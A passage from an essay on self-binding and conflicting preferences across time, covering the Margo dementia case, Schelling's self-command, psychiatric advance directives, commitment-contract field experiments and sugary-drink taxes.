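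The conflict is hardest to resolve when illness changes the person. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her found her remarkably happy. She enjoyed her books, although she seemed to turn to pages at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin imagines that, before her illness, she had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening disease she developed once she had dementia.

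Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences, like Margo's enjoyment of painting. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as independence or being a good parent. He argues that a person can't form new critical interests once she has lost any sense of her life as a whole, but the ones she formed earlier remain hers. In his view, if she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, keeping her alive is bad for her, even though she enjoys each day.

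In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser, who works on law and medical ethics, gives Margo's present interests more weight. Margo enjoys her life, and a doctor who withholds simple treatment takes that life from her for the sake of values she no longer holds. Dresser also doubts that people know enough about dementia to judge it in advance, and that everyone thinks of their own life as a story whose ending has to fit the rest.

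Views about identity affect both positions. Dworkin must assume that the woman who stated the wish and the woman who paints are the same person. Otherwise the wish would be about someone else. On Parfit's view, the connections between them may be so weak that the earlier woman has little claim to decide for the later one. Korsgaard holds that someone can change drastically and keep her identity if she brings about the change herself, but Margo did not bring about her dementia. So even a philosopher who thinks the landowner remains bound to his younger self might hesitate to say the same of Margo.

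Dresser's doubt about what people know in advance doesn't depend on any theory of identity. If Margo refused treatment because she expected years of misery, she was mistaken about what would happen, and Bernheim's test of characterization failure would give doctors a reason to set her refusal aside. If she expected to be happy and thought such happiness undignified, she made no mistake about the facts, and the conflict is between what she valued before and what she enjoys now.

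## Whether voluntary self-binding settles the conflict

Someone who foresees a conflict with her later self can try to settle it in advance. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of a hotel guest who knows she will want to watch the late film. Normally she would ask for a room with a television. But if she would rather not watch the film, she asks for a room without one, or might pay extra to have the set disconnected.

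A guest who pays to have the television removed from her room seems to settle which of her conflicting preferences should count, a question that has divided economists. She knows that she will want to watch the film, and she has considered both preferences and decided which should prevail. Her decision is a meta-choice, a choice about which of one's own choices should take effect. An economist who follows it only has to take her word, which is credible because she paid, and doesn't have to set β to 1, look for a true self or call the later wish a mistake.

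The same argument favours B over A, since the sophisticated person would give up to 3 units of utility in period 1 to lock in B, but only 1 unit in period 2 to get A back. This might suggest that she wants the lock three times as much as she wants to escape it.

That comparison assumes a common scale. The 3 units are utility in period 1 and the 1 unit is utility in period 2, and her two selves disagree about how to convert one into the other. In period 1, she values a unit of period 2 utility at 0.6 units of period 1 utility. By period 2, the sacrifice she made for the lock is in the past, and no choice she makes can show how much it still matters to her. Treating the units as equal means giving both selves' valuations the same weight, which is part of the dispute.

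Measuring both sacrifices in money doesn't help. Suppose she is short of cash in period 1, when a euro is worth half a unit to her, and receives her salary before period 2, when a euro is worth a tenth of a unit. She would then pay up to €6 for the lock and up to €10 to escape, although she feels the same about A and B as before.

Even on a common scale, the plan would not always attract the higher bid. If B yielded 12 units, the lock would be worth 0.6 × (12 − 10) = 1.2 units to her in period 1, and the escape would be worth 10 − 0.6 × 12 = 2.8 units in period 2. She would then bid more for A, although the long-run criterion would still rank B first.

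### The regress of meta-choices

A defender of the argument can drop the prices and rely only on her choice to bind herself. Bernheim and Rangel object that this choice can't settle the conflict. A meta-choice between deciding in advance and deciding on the day has to come before the day, so the person always makes it at a distance from the reward. But the dispute is about whether people choose better at a distance or close up, and her period-1 self can't judge that impartially because it is one of the parties.

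In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a meta-choice is one more choice situation. Adding it to the welfare-relevant domain can't make P* rank B above A, since extra choices can only remove rankings. To get that ranking, the economist would also have to discard her choice of A in period 2, and he would need a reason to favor the meta-choice over the choice it overrides. He could ask whether she wants her meta-choices to prevail, but her answer would be a second-level meta-choice, which needs its own justification. Bernheim and Rangel see "no logical stopping point", and add that the answers might form a cycle or that each level might contradict the one below.

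At every date before period 2, the person choosing between A and B prefers B, so she would approve of the lock, approve of that approval, and so on at every level. But all these approvals reflect her preference before period 2, so the higher levels add nothing to the first.

The objection defeats the claim that her choices alone settle the conflict, but someone could still argue that a free person has the right to bind herself, whatever this reveals about her welfare. The economist Schelling points out that full freedom includes the freedom to take on obligations. When he gave his lecture, American law enforced promises to other people but not promises to oneself. A guest at a weight-loss farm could agree to pay only if the staff managed to keep her there, but they had to let her go when she asked, and she couldn't sue them for it afterwards. Schelling did not call for the law to enforce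 promises to oneself, and he thought it an empirical question whether people would be better off if it did.

### Which self to trust

The classic story of self-binding is Homer's. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose songs lure sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them not to release him however much he begs. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates can know which Ulysses to trust.

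Schelling reports that the political theorist Jon Elster proposed an asymmetry between the selves as a basis for identifying the authentic one. Typically, only one self plans ahead and arranges to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode while in charge. By this test, the shipmates should trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up.

But a self who plans ahead can plan badly. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling 1980), a warm boy goes to bed with one blanket too few in order to toughen himself, and a cold boy wakes in the night and curses him. The warm boy does all the planning because he is the one awake at bedtime, which doesn't show that he is right about the blanket.

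Elster later returned to the difficulties of self-binding in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), which examines the traditional claim that people bind themselves in a cold state to prevent decisions in a hot one. One of Schelling's examples fits that claim badly. A man enlists in the army in a fit of patriotism after an inspiring film, and the law will hold him to it because the army has an interest in the contract. If he wants to leave once the mood has passed, his hot self has bound his cold one, and his having signed voluntarily is a poor reason to side with the self who signed.

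Schelling doubts that anyone can judge such conflicts impartially. People whose moods merely change can usually plan for all of them, as when someone with no appetite after breakfast still plans a sensible dinner. When a person's preferences really conflict, he thinks, this internal manager is missing, and each self has strong views about what the other does when in charge. He claims only that people behave as if they had several selves. He also admits to a bias, because he writes only when he is awake and the self who would rather stay in bed has nobody to speak for him. In Schelling's view, a bystander ends up taking a side. Daniel Read, one of the two researchers behind the Amsterdam snack experiment, took up the same question in *Which side are you on?* (2006), a paper on the ethics of self-command.

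### Endorsement at other dates

One reply is that her later selves also want restraint. Suppose that in period 2, just as she takes A, someone offers to lock in the patient option for a similar choice in periods 5 and 6. Both payoffs are still in the future, so she accepts. She supports restraint as a policy even while she gives in, and makes an exception only for today. Caliendo and Findley found that, given enough choices of this kind, all her selves can prefer full restraint to none.

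She accepts the offer to bind herself while she is enjoying the reward, which counts against the idea that she does so because she has forgotten how good it is. But the next temptation is still some way off, and she never supports restraint for the choice in front of her. Her acceptance is therefore better evidence for letting her bind her future choices than for overruling her present one. It is also not evidence about choices that a person faces only once.

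### Thanks afterwards

Schelling's lecture opens with a choice that arises only once, taken from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands what will happen if the wound isn't sealed, but he begs the men not to burn him. Three sailors hold him down, and later in the story he shows no sign of resentment.

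Schelling first thought this an easy case because, in Ahab's place, he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder what the thanks would prove. If someone hurts another person to save Schelling's life, Schelling's gratitude doesn't show that the rescuer did right, and the Ahab who survives may stand in much the same relation to the Ahab who suffered. Schelling imagines learning, just after he has thanked his rescuers, that the other leg is infected too. He might want to take back his thanks for fear that they would burn him again. He tentatively concludes that he does not know how to tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth.

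Binding a person can also cause their later gratitude. If the sailors had let Ahab die, he could not have complained afterward, so only one verdict was ever possible. A woman whose friends hold her to daily piano practice may come to love the piano and thank them, but if they had let her stop, she might have been just as glad of her free evenings.

The example of A and B shows that such gratitude proves little. A period-3 self who ignores the past will be grateful for any lock that brings her B, even if B yields only 1 unit and both her earlier selves strongly preferred A.

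People's gratitude for being held to their plans is better evidence if they might not have felt it. We would want to know how many people resent being held to their plans, and whether unrestrained people wish they had been restrained. If most people in both groups favor restraint, the restraint itself is less likely to explain their attitudes. Even then, both groups give their opinion after the temptation has passed.

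### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers a way to choose between conflicting desires without waiting for the person's later judgment. In a 1971 article, he distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants the craving not to move him to act. When the addict takes the drug, he acts against the desire he identifies with.

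Frankfurt's distinction can avoid the problem of distance, because an addict may reject his craving while he feels it. If the person takes A in period 2 while wishing that A did not tempt her, she holds both attitudes at once, and we no longer have to choose between periods. But nothing in the β and δ model implies that she has this wish. She may take A and be content to be the kind of person who takes it. Frankfurt's distinction then gives no reason to overrule her, and her earlier wish to be different is just another attitude from period 1.

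Critics, including the philosopher Gary Watson, also asked why a desire should have more authority merely because it is about another desire. We can ask whether the addict wants his second-order desire, then whether he wants that third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end this regress by identifying decisively with one of her desires. But a person can identify with a harmful desire. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose fear of fat has become a phobia. Such a girl may wholeheartedly want not to act on her hunger, but few people would conclude that her family should help her starve.

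### Psychiatric self-binding directives

In a psychiatric self-binding directive, a person tells her doctors to treat her during a future episode of severe illness even if she refuses at the time. Seneca already mentions people who, knowing how they behave when ill, give orders that nobody is to obey them in sickness. Writers on mental health have promoted formal directives since the 1970s, and laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them. Under the Dutch act on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, a patient who is able to judge her own interests can draw up a directive with her clinician. It must describe the circumstances in which she wants compulsory treatment, and a judge must still authorise the treatment when the time comes.

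The largest survey of patients' views on such directives is by Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The researchers asked whether it was a good idea for a person's advance plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. They analysed answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

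These figures may overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on the list completed a questionnaire, counting carers, and they read at the start of the question that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea. Approving of an idea is also easier than signing a directive. But many respondents were judging from experience. Of the 565 whose written reasons the researchers analysed, about a third had experienced compulsory detention, with a higher proportion among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%).

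The supporters' reasons are more informative than their number. Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that depression makes them want to die, which they don't want when they are well. Others expected a directive to get them treated sooner or give them more control. One person who had already authorised staff to detain them said that doing so "gives back the power to me".

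If these people were well when they replied, the survey has the weakness that Bernheim and Rangel identify, since the planning self is judging the refusing self. But the supporters mostly argue that they can't assess their options properly when ill, rather than that a plan should win because it is a plan. Doctors can look for evidence of this without first deciding which self is authentic. Bernheim and Rangel likewise give self-binding no special authority. They rely on an addict's advance arrangements because drug cues impair how she processes information, and a person who takes A with a clear head has no such impairment.

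Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the directive. Two fifths said that their thinking when unwell can still be valid, and the same proportion raised objections of principle, such as the right to make bad decisions. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state. This person thought severe depression was far more destructive but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating both. The United Nations committee on the rights of disabled people goes further than most of these opponents, rejecting the idea of impaired decision-making capacity altogether and calling for an end to involuntary treatment.

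The case for a directive therefore depends heavily on when doctors may use it. The most controversial proposal that Gergel and colleagues discuss would let doctors follow the directive even if the patient could still decide for herself, so her earlier choice would override her present one. Most of the respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once illness had impaired their judgement. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against directives in 50 articles. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports that the researchers want pilot projects for directives that depend on capacity. They call for checks on informed consent and capacity, help in drafting, and independent review. These checks would not justify following the manic patient's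 directive if she turned out to understand her situation fully. Her doctors would then face a disagreement between two competent selves, and they could not tell from her earlier signature which one was right.

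## Field experiments on commitment contracts

Outside medicine, economists have studied self-binding by offering people commitment contracts, which are commitment devices that give the signer no money she couldn't have had without signing. Only someone who expects to break her plans has a use for such a contract, so economists have often treated signing as proof that a person knows about her present bias and would benefit from restraint. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 33 studies of demand for these contracts and found that only 17 mentioned other reasons people might sign.

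### Contracts for more exercise and for less

Carrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer. Most answered similar questions with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. Any of these choices could be carried out, so members had a reason to take each one seriously.

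Someone who wants to make herself exercise might choose the contract for more visits, and someone who thinks she exercises too much might choose the one for fewer, but nobody trying to control herself has a reason to choose both. At the 8-visit threshold, 64% of members chose the contract for more visits, compared with 49% at 12 and 32% at 16, while between 27% and 34% chose the one for fewer. At each threshold, nearly half of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose the one for fewer, and people who chose one were more likely to choose the other.

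Carrera and colleagues explain this by noisy valuation, meaning that people make random errors when they judge what a complicated offer is worth. These errors can cancel out on average when people name a price, but not when they can only say yes or no. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option. Then 4.5% of people sign because they want to and 9.5% sign by mistake, so 14% sign in total, about two thirds of them by mistake. The people most prone to error will tend to accept both kinds of contract. Some people may also feel pressure to say yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something worthless.

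Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. About 95% of members answered two numeracy questions correctly, and excluding everyone who failed a check of attention or understanding lowered demand for fewer-visit contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members didn't confuse the two kinds of contract either. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the terms of a contract for more visits and less likely to meet those of a contract for fewer.

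### What happened when people learned about their overconfidence

Without any payment, members expected to visit 11.5 times in four weeks, but they went 7.2 times. Before asking about contracts, the researchers gave a random half of the members information about this tendency. In the first round, they only showed a graph of the member's past visits, which had no effect. In later rounds, they also asked members to work out their weekly average from the graph and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members made more realistic forecasts, and fewer of them signed contracts for more visits.

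If people signed mainly because they were aware of their present bias, this information should have increased demand. But someone who realises that she will probably miss the target also sees that she will probably lose the $80. Even someone fully aware of her present bias may be right to refuse, because on some days going to the gym is not worth it for her, and a contract would penalise her for staying at home on those days too.

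Carrera and colleagues also measured the wish for restraint without asking a yes-or-no question. If a member expects to make eight visits, a small rise in the payment per visit should be worth about eight times that rise to her. If she values it more highly, the excess is what she would pay to change her own behaviour. On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78. The information raised the amount they would pay for such changes, which fits the idea that it made them more aware of their bias. However, members who would pay more were only slightly more likely to sign a contract. Many members did want some restraint, but their decisions about the contracts didn't reliably show which members those were.

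### Why a subsidy did better

Carrera and colleagues estimated the effect on welfare by fitting the β and δ model to members' forecasts, attendance and valuations. They put β at 0.55, members' own estimate of it (β̂) at 0.84, and the perceived long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66. By these estimates, people who signed the 12-visit contract made about 2.5 extra visits but were worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 each. The losses were $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit one.

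The signers lose because many of them forfeit the $80. In the last round, when the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract to some members at random, 35% of those who had wanted it missed the target. The contract raised attendance about as much among members who hadn't wanted it (4.0 visits) as among those who had (3.5). If forfeited money counts as a transfer to someone else instead of a loss, the contracts do slightly more good than harm.

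A subsidy of $1.90 a visit for every member would raise average attendance by as much as offering the 12-visit contract, and would produce a net gain of $4.39 per member, counting the subsidy as a transfer. The subsidy does better than the contract because it spreads the extra visits more evenly. The contract affects only the members who sign it, and they don't have more to gain from exercise than other members. They also tend to put off their visits until close to the deadline, and then have to go on inconvenient days. With a subsidy, people can add the visits that are least inconvenient for them.

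These results assume the long-run criterion, which matters more to the case for the subsidy than to the case against the contracts. On the day, a member with a β of 0.55 values the $9.66 benefit of a visit at about $5.31. According to the model, she already goes whenever the effort costs her less than that, so any visit that a payment adds costs her more than she values it that day. By that valuation, neither the subsidy nor the contract would produce worthwhile exercise, but the signers would still have forfeited their money.

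The experiment tested only one kind of contract, and the researchers supplied the money. Carrera and colleagues accept that people might make fewer errors with more at stake, and that other contracts might benefit the people who sign them.

### Penalties that are too small

A person can also harm herself by signing a contract that is too weak. Suppose that in period 1 the person choosing between A and B can set a penalty that she will pay at once if she takes A. In period 2 she will value A at 10 and B at 9, so only a penalty above 1 will stop her. But she is partially naive and expects her β to be 0.65 instead of 0.6. She therefore expects to value B at 9.75 and sets a penalty of 0.5, which she thinks is more than enough. In period 2 she takes A, pays the penalty and ends up with 9.5 instead of the 10 she would have had without the contract.

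If she were fully sophisticated, she would set a penalty just above 1 and get B, and if she were fully naive, she would see no need for a penalty and take A without paying one. She pays for a contract that doesn't work only because she is partially sophisticated. This leaves her worse off whichever self is right about A and B, because she still gets A but also pays the penalty. Her period 1 self, her period 2 self and the long-run criterion all rank that below A alone. Bernheim's test of characterization failure would also treat her signing as a mistake, because she was wrong about what the contract would make her do.

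John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found signs of this problem in a savings experiment in the Philippines. A bank's staff visited 913 people who expected a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and helped them draw up a savings plan lasting three to six months. Everyone could open an ordinary account with a free opening balance. The bank offered a random half an account that committed them to regular deposits. These customers chose their own penalty for default, which went to charity. The bank offered a quarter an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set, and the remaining quarter no commitment.

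Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account with regular deposits opened one. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos, or about three days' wages, compared with 148 pesos for the account that blocked withdrawals. But 55% of the people who committed to regular deposits defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened immediately after the person opened the account, so few defaulters had saved much.

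Most people either stopped after the opening balance or completed the plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but illness and lost income would probably have struck throughout the savings period. John suggests that many people had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. She measured sophistication indirectly, by combining people's reversals in survey choices with how much temptation they reported. For a given level of inconsistency, more sophisticated people were less likely to sign, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

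John's model shows why greater self-knowledge can reduce demand for commitment contracts. A penalty large enough to work is risky for someone who may lose her income and be unable to save, so a person who understands her bias may refuse it. A person who underestimates her bias thinks a small penalty will be enough, so the contract looks cheap to her.

Bai, Handel, Miguel and Rao found a similar pattern when they offered people in India the chance to pay in advance for preventive doctor's visits for high blood pressure. According to John's review, about 14% accepted, and only 34% of those attended any of the visits they had paid for. Carrera and colleagues report that Bai's team estimated β at 0.37 and β̂ at 0.8, and concluded that the contracts probably left people worse off. But Bai's team inferred these parameters from people's decisions to sign, so noise in how people valued the contracts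 could have distorted the estimates.

People can keep their commitment contracts. In an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, data-entry workers chose daily targets and lost half their pay if they missed them. They met the targets 97% of the time. John notes that the stakes were large and that the workers set cautious targets.

### Groceries ordered a week ahead

None of these figures shows how a signer would have behaved if nobody had offered her a contract. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger observed this directly in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). They ran a free grocery delivery service for 389 customers of shops in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them it was an experiment. Customers ordered $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. When the order arrived a week later, the delivery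 person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

46% of customers exchanged something before they could commit. Where the exchanges changed the balance between healthy and unhealthy food, 86% reduced the share of fruit and vegetables. For a later delivery, the researchers let customers choose in advance whether to give up the option to exchange, and 53% gave it up at least once. But only 44% of those who had made exchanges earlier gave it up, compared with 60% of those who had not.

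Customers who had kept to their orders gave up an option they probably wouldn't have used, so the offer mostly attracted people it couldn't help. The share who committed was also lower in Chicago (33%) than in Los Angeles (78%). The researchers asked Chicago customers by phone a few days before the delivery, and Los Angeles customers in person just after they had ordered. The customers differed too, so the timing may not be the reason, but the gap makes it hard to treat either figure as the true demand for commitment.

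Sadoff and colleagues then judged the results by three standards, each based on a different estimate of how much a person valued features of food, such as fat content or being a fruit or vegetable. One estimate used her advance order, another used what she kept at the door, and the third used only the foods she treated the same way both times. The table shows the predicted effect of three policies, as a percentage of 474 orders that customers placed before they could commit. The policy makes no difference to the remaining orders.

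| Policy | Advance choices | Choices at the door | Consistent choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment | 12.5% better, 5.9% worse | 7.2% better, 11.2% worse | 9.7% better, 8.7% worse |
| Hold everyone to the order | 28.7% better, 14.1% worse | 14.8% better, 28.1% worse | 21.5% better, 21.3% worse |
| Hold only selected people to it | 21.3% better, 0.2% worse | 14.6% better, 7.0% worse | 21.5% better, none worse |

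Offering commitment helps more people than it harms when judged by their advance choices, but the reverse is true when judged by their choices at the door. Making selected people keep their orders does well by all three standards. However, nobody can come out worse off by the last standard, because the researchers used it to select those people.

That standard also ranks options that P* does not. If someone swaps an orange for a pastry, P* leaves the two unranked, but Sadoff and colleagues rank them by extrapolating from her other choices. For example, if she always keeps her apples and never orders crisps, they infer that she values fruit and that the swap probably made her worse off. This assumes that her tastes in foods that didn't tempt her also apply to foods that did. Someone who thinks people judge a pastry best when it is in front of them would reject that assumption.

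### A more informative experiment

In all these studies, people decided whether to sign before the temptation arrived, so their decisions show at most what they wanted at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a preference for restraint at one time can't by itself show that it should override later preferences. Broken contracts can show that people misjudged their later behaviour, but even when a contract works, we can't tell from that whether the person is better off for having kept it.

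A better experiment would ask the same people before, during and after the temptation. Researchers could correct gym members' forecasts of their attendance, then ask how much they would pay for a contract and for its opposite. They could then assign the contract at random, regardless of who wanted it. On a day when a member had planned to exercise, they could ask her how much she would pay to be free of the contract, or to be bound by it if she wasn't already. They could carry out only a few of these requests, chosen at random, so that most assignments stayed in place. A month later they could offer everyone the contract again.

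The answers would help to separate error from conflict. If people who had experienced the contract no longer wanted it, their original demand was probably a mistake. Some evidence suggests that experience matters. Kaur and colleagues found that inconsistent behaviour predicted data-entry workers' demand for commitment only after the workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. John also offered her savers a second round, and their responses suggested that many had signed the first time by mistake.

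If both bound and unbound members wanted the contract at every date, including when they were deciding whether to go to the gym, little conflict would remain. If they instead kept paying for restraint in advance and for release on the day, researchers would have better data but would still have to choose between A and B.

Asking members for their opinions afterwards wouldn't settle the conflict, because by then the effort is over. Making them back those opinions with money wouldn't help either, because they could only pay to be bound next month, which is another choice made in advance.

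## Corrective taxes and the case of sugary drinks

A government can restrain people without asking them to sign anything, by taxing what it thinks they consume too much of. In the gym experiment, a small payment for every visit did more good than commitment contracts. A tax on sugary drinks also uses a financial incentive, but to discourage a choice rather than encourage one. To set the rate, the government needs to know how much harm people do to themselves without fully weighing it. Economists call this harm an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is harm to other people, and its size depends on the welfare criterion.

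### From a choice of self to a tax rate

Suppose an ounce of soda costs a buyer p now and does her harm worth h later, for instance by raising her risk of diabetes. Each further ounce gives her less pleasure than the one before. If she is present-biased, she counts only a fraction β of the later harm, so she keeps drinking until the pleasure of one more ounce equals p + βh. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, so she should stop when that pleasure equals p + h. The internality is the difference, (1 − β)h per ounce. With a tax of that size, she stops where she would have planned to stop.

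With h at 5 cents and β at 0.7, she takes 3.5 cents of the harm into account and neglects 1.5 cents. The tax is therefore 1.5 cents an ounce, or 18 cents on a 12-ounce can. If the standard is instead the buyer's own judgment at the moment of purchase, 3.5 cents is the right weight for the harm, and the tax should be zero.

Even that buyer may want a tax that lasts. Suppose each cent of tax makes her drink 10 ounces less a week, and the government returns the revenue to her as a fixed sum. A tax of 1.5 cents cuts her drinking by 15 ounces. By her valuation at the till, those ounces were worth 11.25 cents more than they cost her, so she loses that much this week. By the long-run criterion, she also avoids 22.5 cents of neglected harm, so she gains 11.25 cents overall. She already takes the long-run view of next week's drinking, and values that week's gain at 0.7 × 11.25, or about 7.9 cents.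 If the tax lasts at least two more weeks, she is better off with it by her own present standard, although she would rather it started next week.

The formula assumes she feels the price at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, treat the price as a future cost too, because money spent on crisps today can't be spent on something else later. She then gives too little weight to the tax as well as to the harm, so the tax has to be ((1 − β)/β)(h + p). If soda costs 4 cents an ounce, the tax is about 3.9 cents an ounce instead of 1.5. They say their conclusions don't depend on this assumption. That is true of the case for having a tax, but the rate clearly does depend on it.

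Buyers may also overlook a tax. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024), a paper on sports betting, adds inattention to O'Donoghue and Rabin's model and finds that inattention raises the best tax rate. If the soda buyer notices only half of the tax, the government has to charge 3 cents to get the effect of a 1.5-cent tax that she fully notices. If she notices none of it, no rate will change what she drinks.

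### One tax for many buyers

A shop can't charge each customer a different tax rate. Suppose Anna has a β of 0.7 and an internality of 1.5 cents an ounce, while Ben has no present bias and no internality. When the government raises the tax a little, every ounce Anna gives up brings a gain of 1.5 cents minus the tax already in place, and every ounce Ben gives up brings a loss equal to that tax. These gains and losses balance at the best rate, so it equals the average internality, with each person weighted by how much their consumption responds to the tax.

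| Ounces Anna gives up per cent of tax | Ounces Ben gives up per cent of tax | Best tax (cents an ounce) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The simple average of the two internalities is 0.75 cents in every row. The best tax is higher than this average when the more biased person responds more, and lower when she responds less. Haavio and Kotakorpi's *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) argues that under reasonable assumptions the best tax exceeds the average distortion. It also finds that people with self-control problems would typically vote for a tax lower than the best one.

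A low tax does little harm to people like Ben. If the tax is a tenth of a cent per ounce and Ben and Anna each give up one ounce, Ben loses about a twentieth of a cent, because he was almost indifferent to that ounce anyway. Anna gains about 1.45 cents, 29 times what Ben loses. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in their model this makes some tax worthwhile whatever the mix of tastes and self-control problems, as long as everyone's gains and losses count equally. They conjecture that even a tax of 20 or 30% on crisps would do little harm to fully rational people.

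How high the tax should be is much less certain, because it depends heavily on β, which can't yet be measured in a whole population to within a few hundredths. In one of their examples, the future health cost is twice the price and half the population is present-biased. The best tax is 1.5% of the price if those people have a β of 0.99, and 14.9% if they have a β of 0.9. At Cheung and colleagues' average of 0.75, the same formula gives 36%. *Obesity paternalism and the fat tax* criticises this sensitivity in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2006 model, where the tax rises from 5% to 28% to 63% as β falls from 0.99 to 0.95 to 0.9, given relatively high health costs.

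### Who pays and who gains

Present bias makes people consume more sugary drinks, so biased people pay more of the tax. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, money moves from them to everyone else. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) showed in *Optimal sin taxes* that such taxes can leave everyone better off.

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same tastes, but present bias alone makes Anna drink 100 ounces of soda a week while Ben drinks 85. A tax of 0.75 cents an ounce, with the revenue split equally between them, cuts each person's drinking by 7.5 ounces. Anna gains 8.4 cents from drinking closer to her plan, but pays 5.6 cents more in tax than she gets back. Ben loses 2.8 cents because he drinks less than he should, but receives Anna's 5.6 cents. By the long-run criterion, each is 2.8 cents a week better off. If Anna also liked soda more than Ben does and started at 130 ounces, she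 would pay 16.9 cents more than she got back and end up 8.4 cents worse off.

These sums count a cent as equally valuable whoever receives it. In the United States, poorer households buy more sugary drinks, so a soda tax takes a larger share of their income. In *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky account for this in setting the rate by giving more weight to poorer households' money. The extra weight makes the tax these households pay a reason for a lower rate, but it also makes any improvement in their health count for more, which favors a higher rate.

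Suppose Anna is poor, and a cent is worth 1.5 times as much to society when she has it as when Ben does. If they drank the same amount, the best tax would rise from 0.75 to 0.9 cents an ounce, because Anna is the one it helps. But if she drinks more than Ben, she also pays more of the tax. At 15 ounces more a week, the two effects cancel and the best tax is again 0.75 cents an ounce. At 45 ounces more, it drops to 0.45 cents.

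The best soda tax rate also depends on why poor people drink more soda. If the only reason is that they have less money, the government can help them just as well through the income tax, and the soda tax can focus on correcting consumption. Allcott and his co-authors therefore find that regressivity lowers the best rate most when poor people drink more because their tastes differ. Regressivity also matters more when demand hardly responds to price, since the tax then collects a lot of money and prevents little harm.

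### Estimating overconsumption

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky then applied their theory to sugary drinks in the United States. They tried to measure directly how much less people would drink if they made no mistakes, instead of estimating β.

The researchers started with purchase records from Nielsen's Homescan panel, whose members scan the groceries they bring home. These records showed how much each household bought and how purchases responded to price. The researchers then surveyed panel members, using a quiz to measure their knowledge of nutrition and other questions to learn about their tastes and concern for health. To measure self-control, they asked how far people agreed that "I drink soda pop or other sugar-sweetened beverages more often than I should".

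The researchers next compared households with similar incomes, backgrounds and stated tastes. Those who knew less about nutrition or reported less self-control bought more sugary drinks. The researchers used these differences to predict what each household would buy if it matched a benchmark consumer with the nutrition knowledge of dietitians and nutritionists and no reported lack of self-control. They concluded that the average household would buy 31 to 37% less. The share of consumption due to bias was higher among poorer households.

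An economist can convert overconsumption into a tax by finding the price increase that would reduce purchases as much as removing the bias would. Suppose a household would drink 30% less soda without bias, soda costs 4 cents an ounce, and a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1.2%. A 25% rise would then cut purchases by 30%, so the internality is about 1 cent an ounce. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require estimates of h or β.

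The researchers added the health costs that drinkers impose on others, mainly through shared insurance, and adjusted for redistribution. They estimated that the best national tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. Most American cities with such a tax charge 1 cent. The best rate for a single city could be as much as 60% lower, because residents can shop outside the city.

### Whose choices the benchmark follows

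The self-control question may partly measure taste. If two people have equally good self-control but one enjoys soda more, she may be the one who says she drinks it more often than she should, because she drinks more of it. The method would then count some of her enjoyment as bias. Asking about tastes separately only partly solves this, since people rate their own tastes imprecisely. But careless answers to the self-control question would make the bias look smaller than it is, so the overall estimate could be too high or too low.

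Dietitians raise a similar problem. They know more about nutrition than most people, but they may also have chosen their work because they care especially about health, or they may not want to be seen with a sugary drink. To the extent that these motives explain why they consume fewer sugary drinks, teaching other people the same facts would not reduce their consumption by as much.

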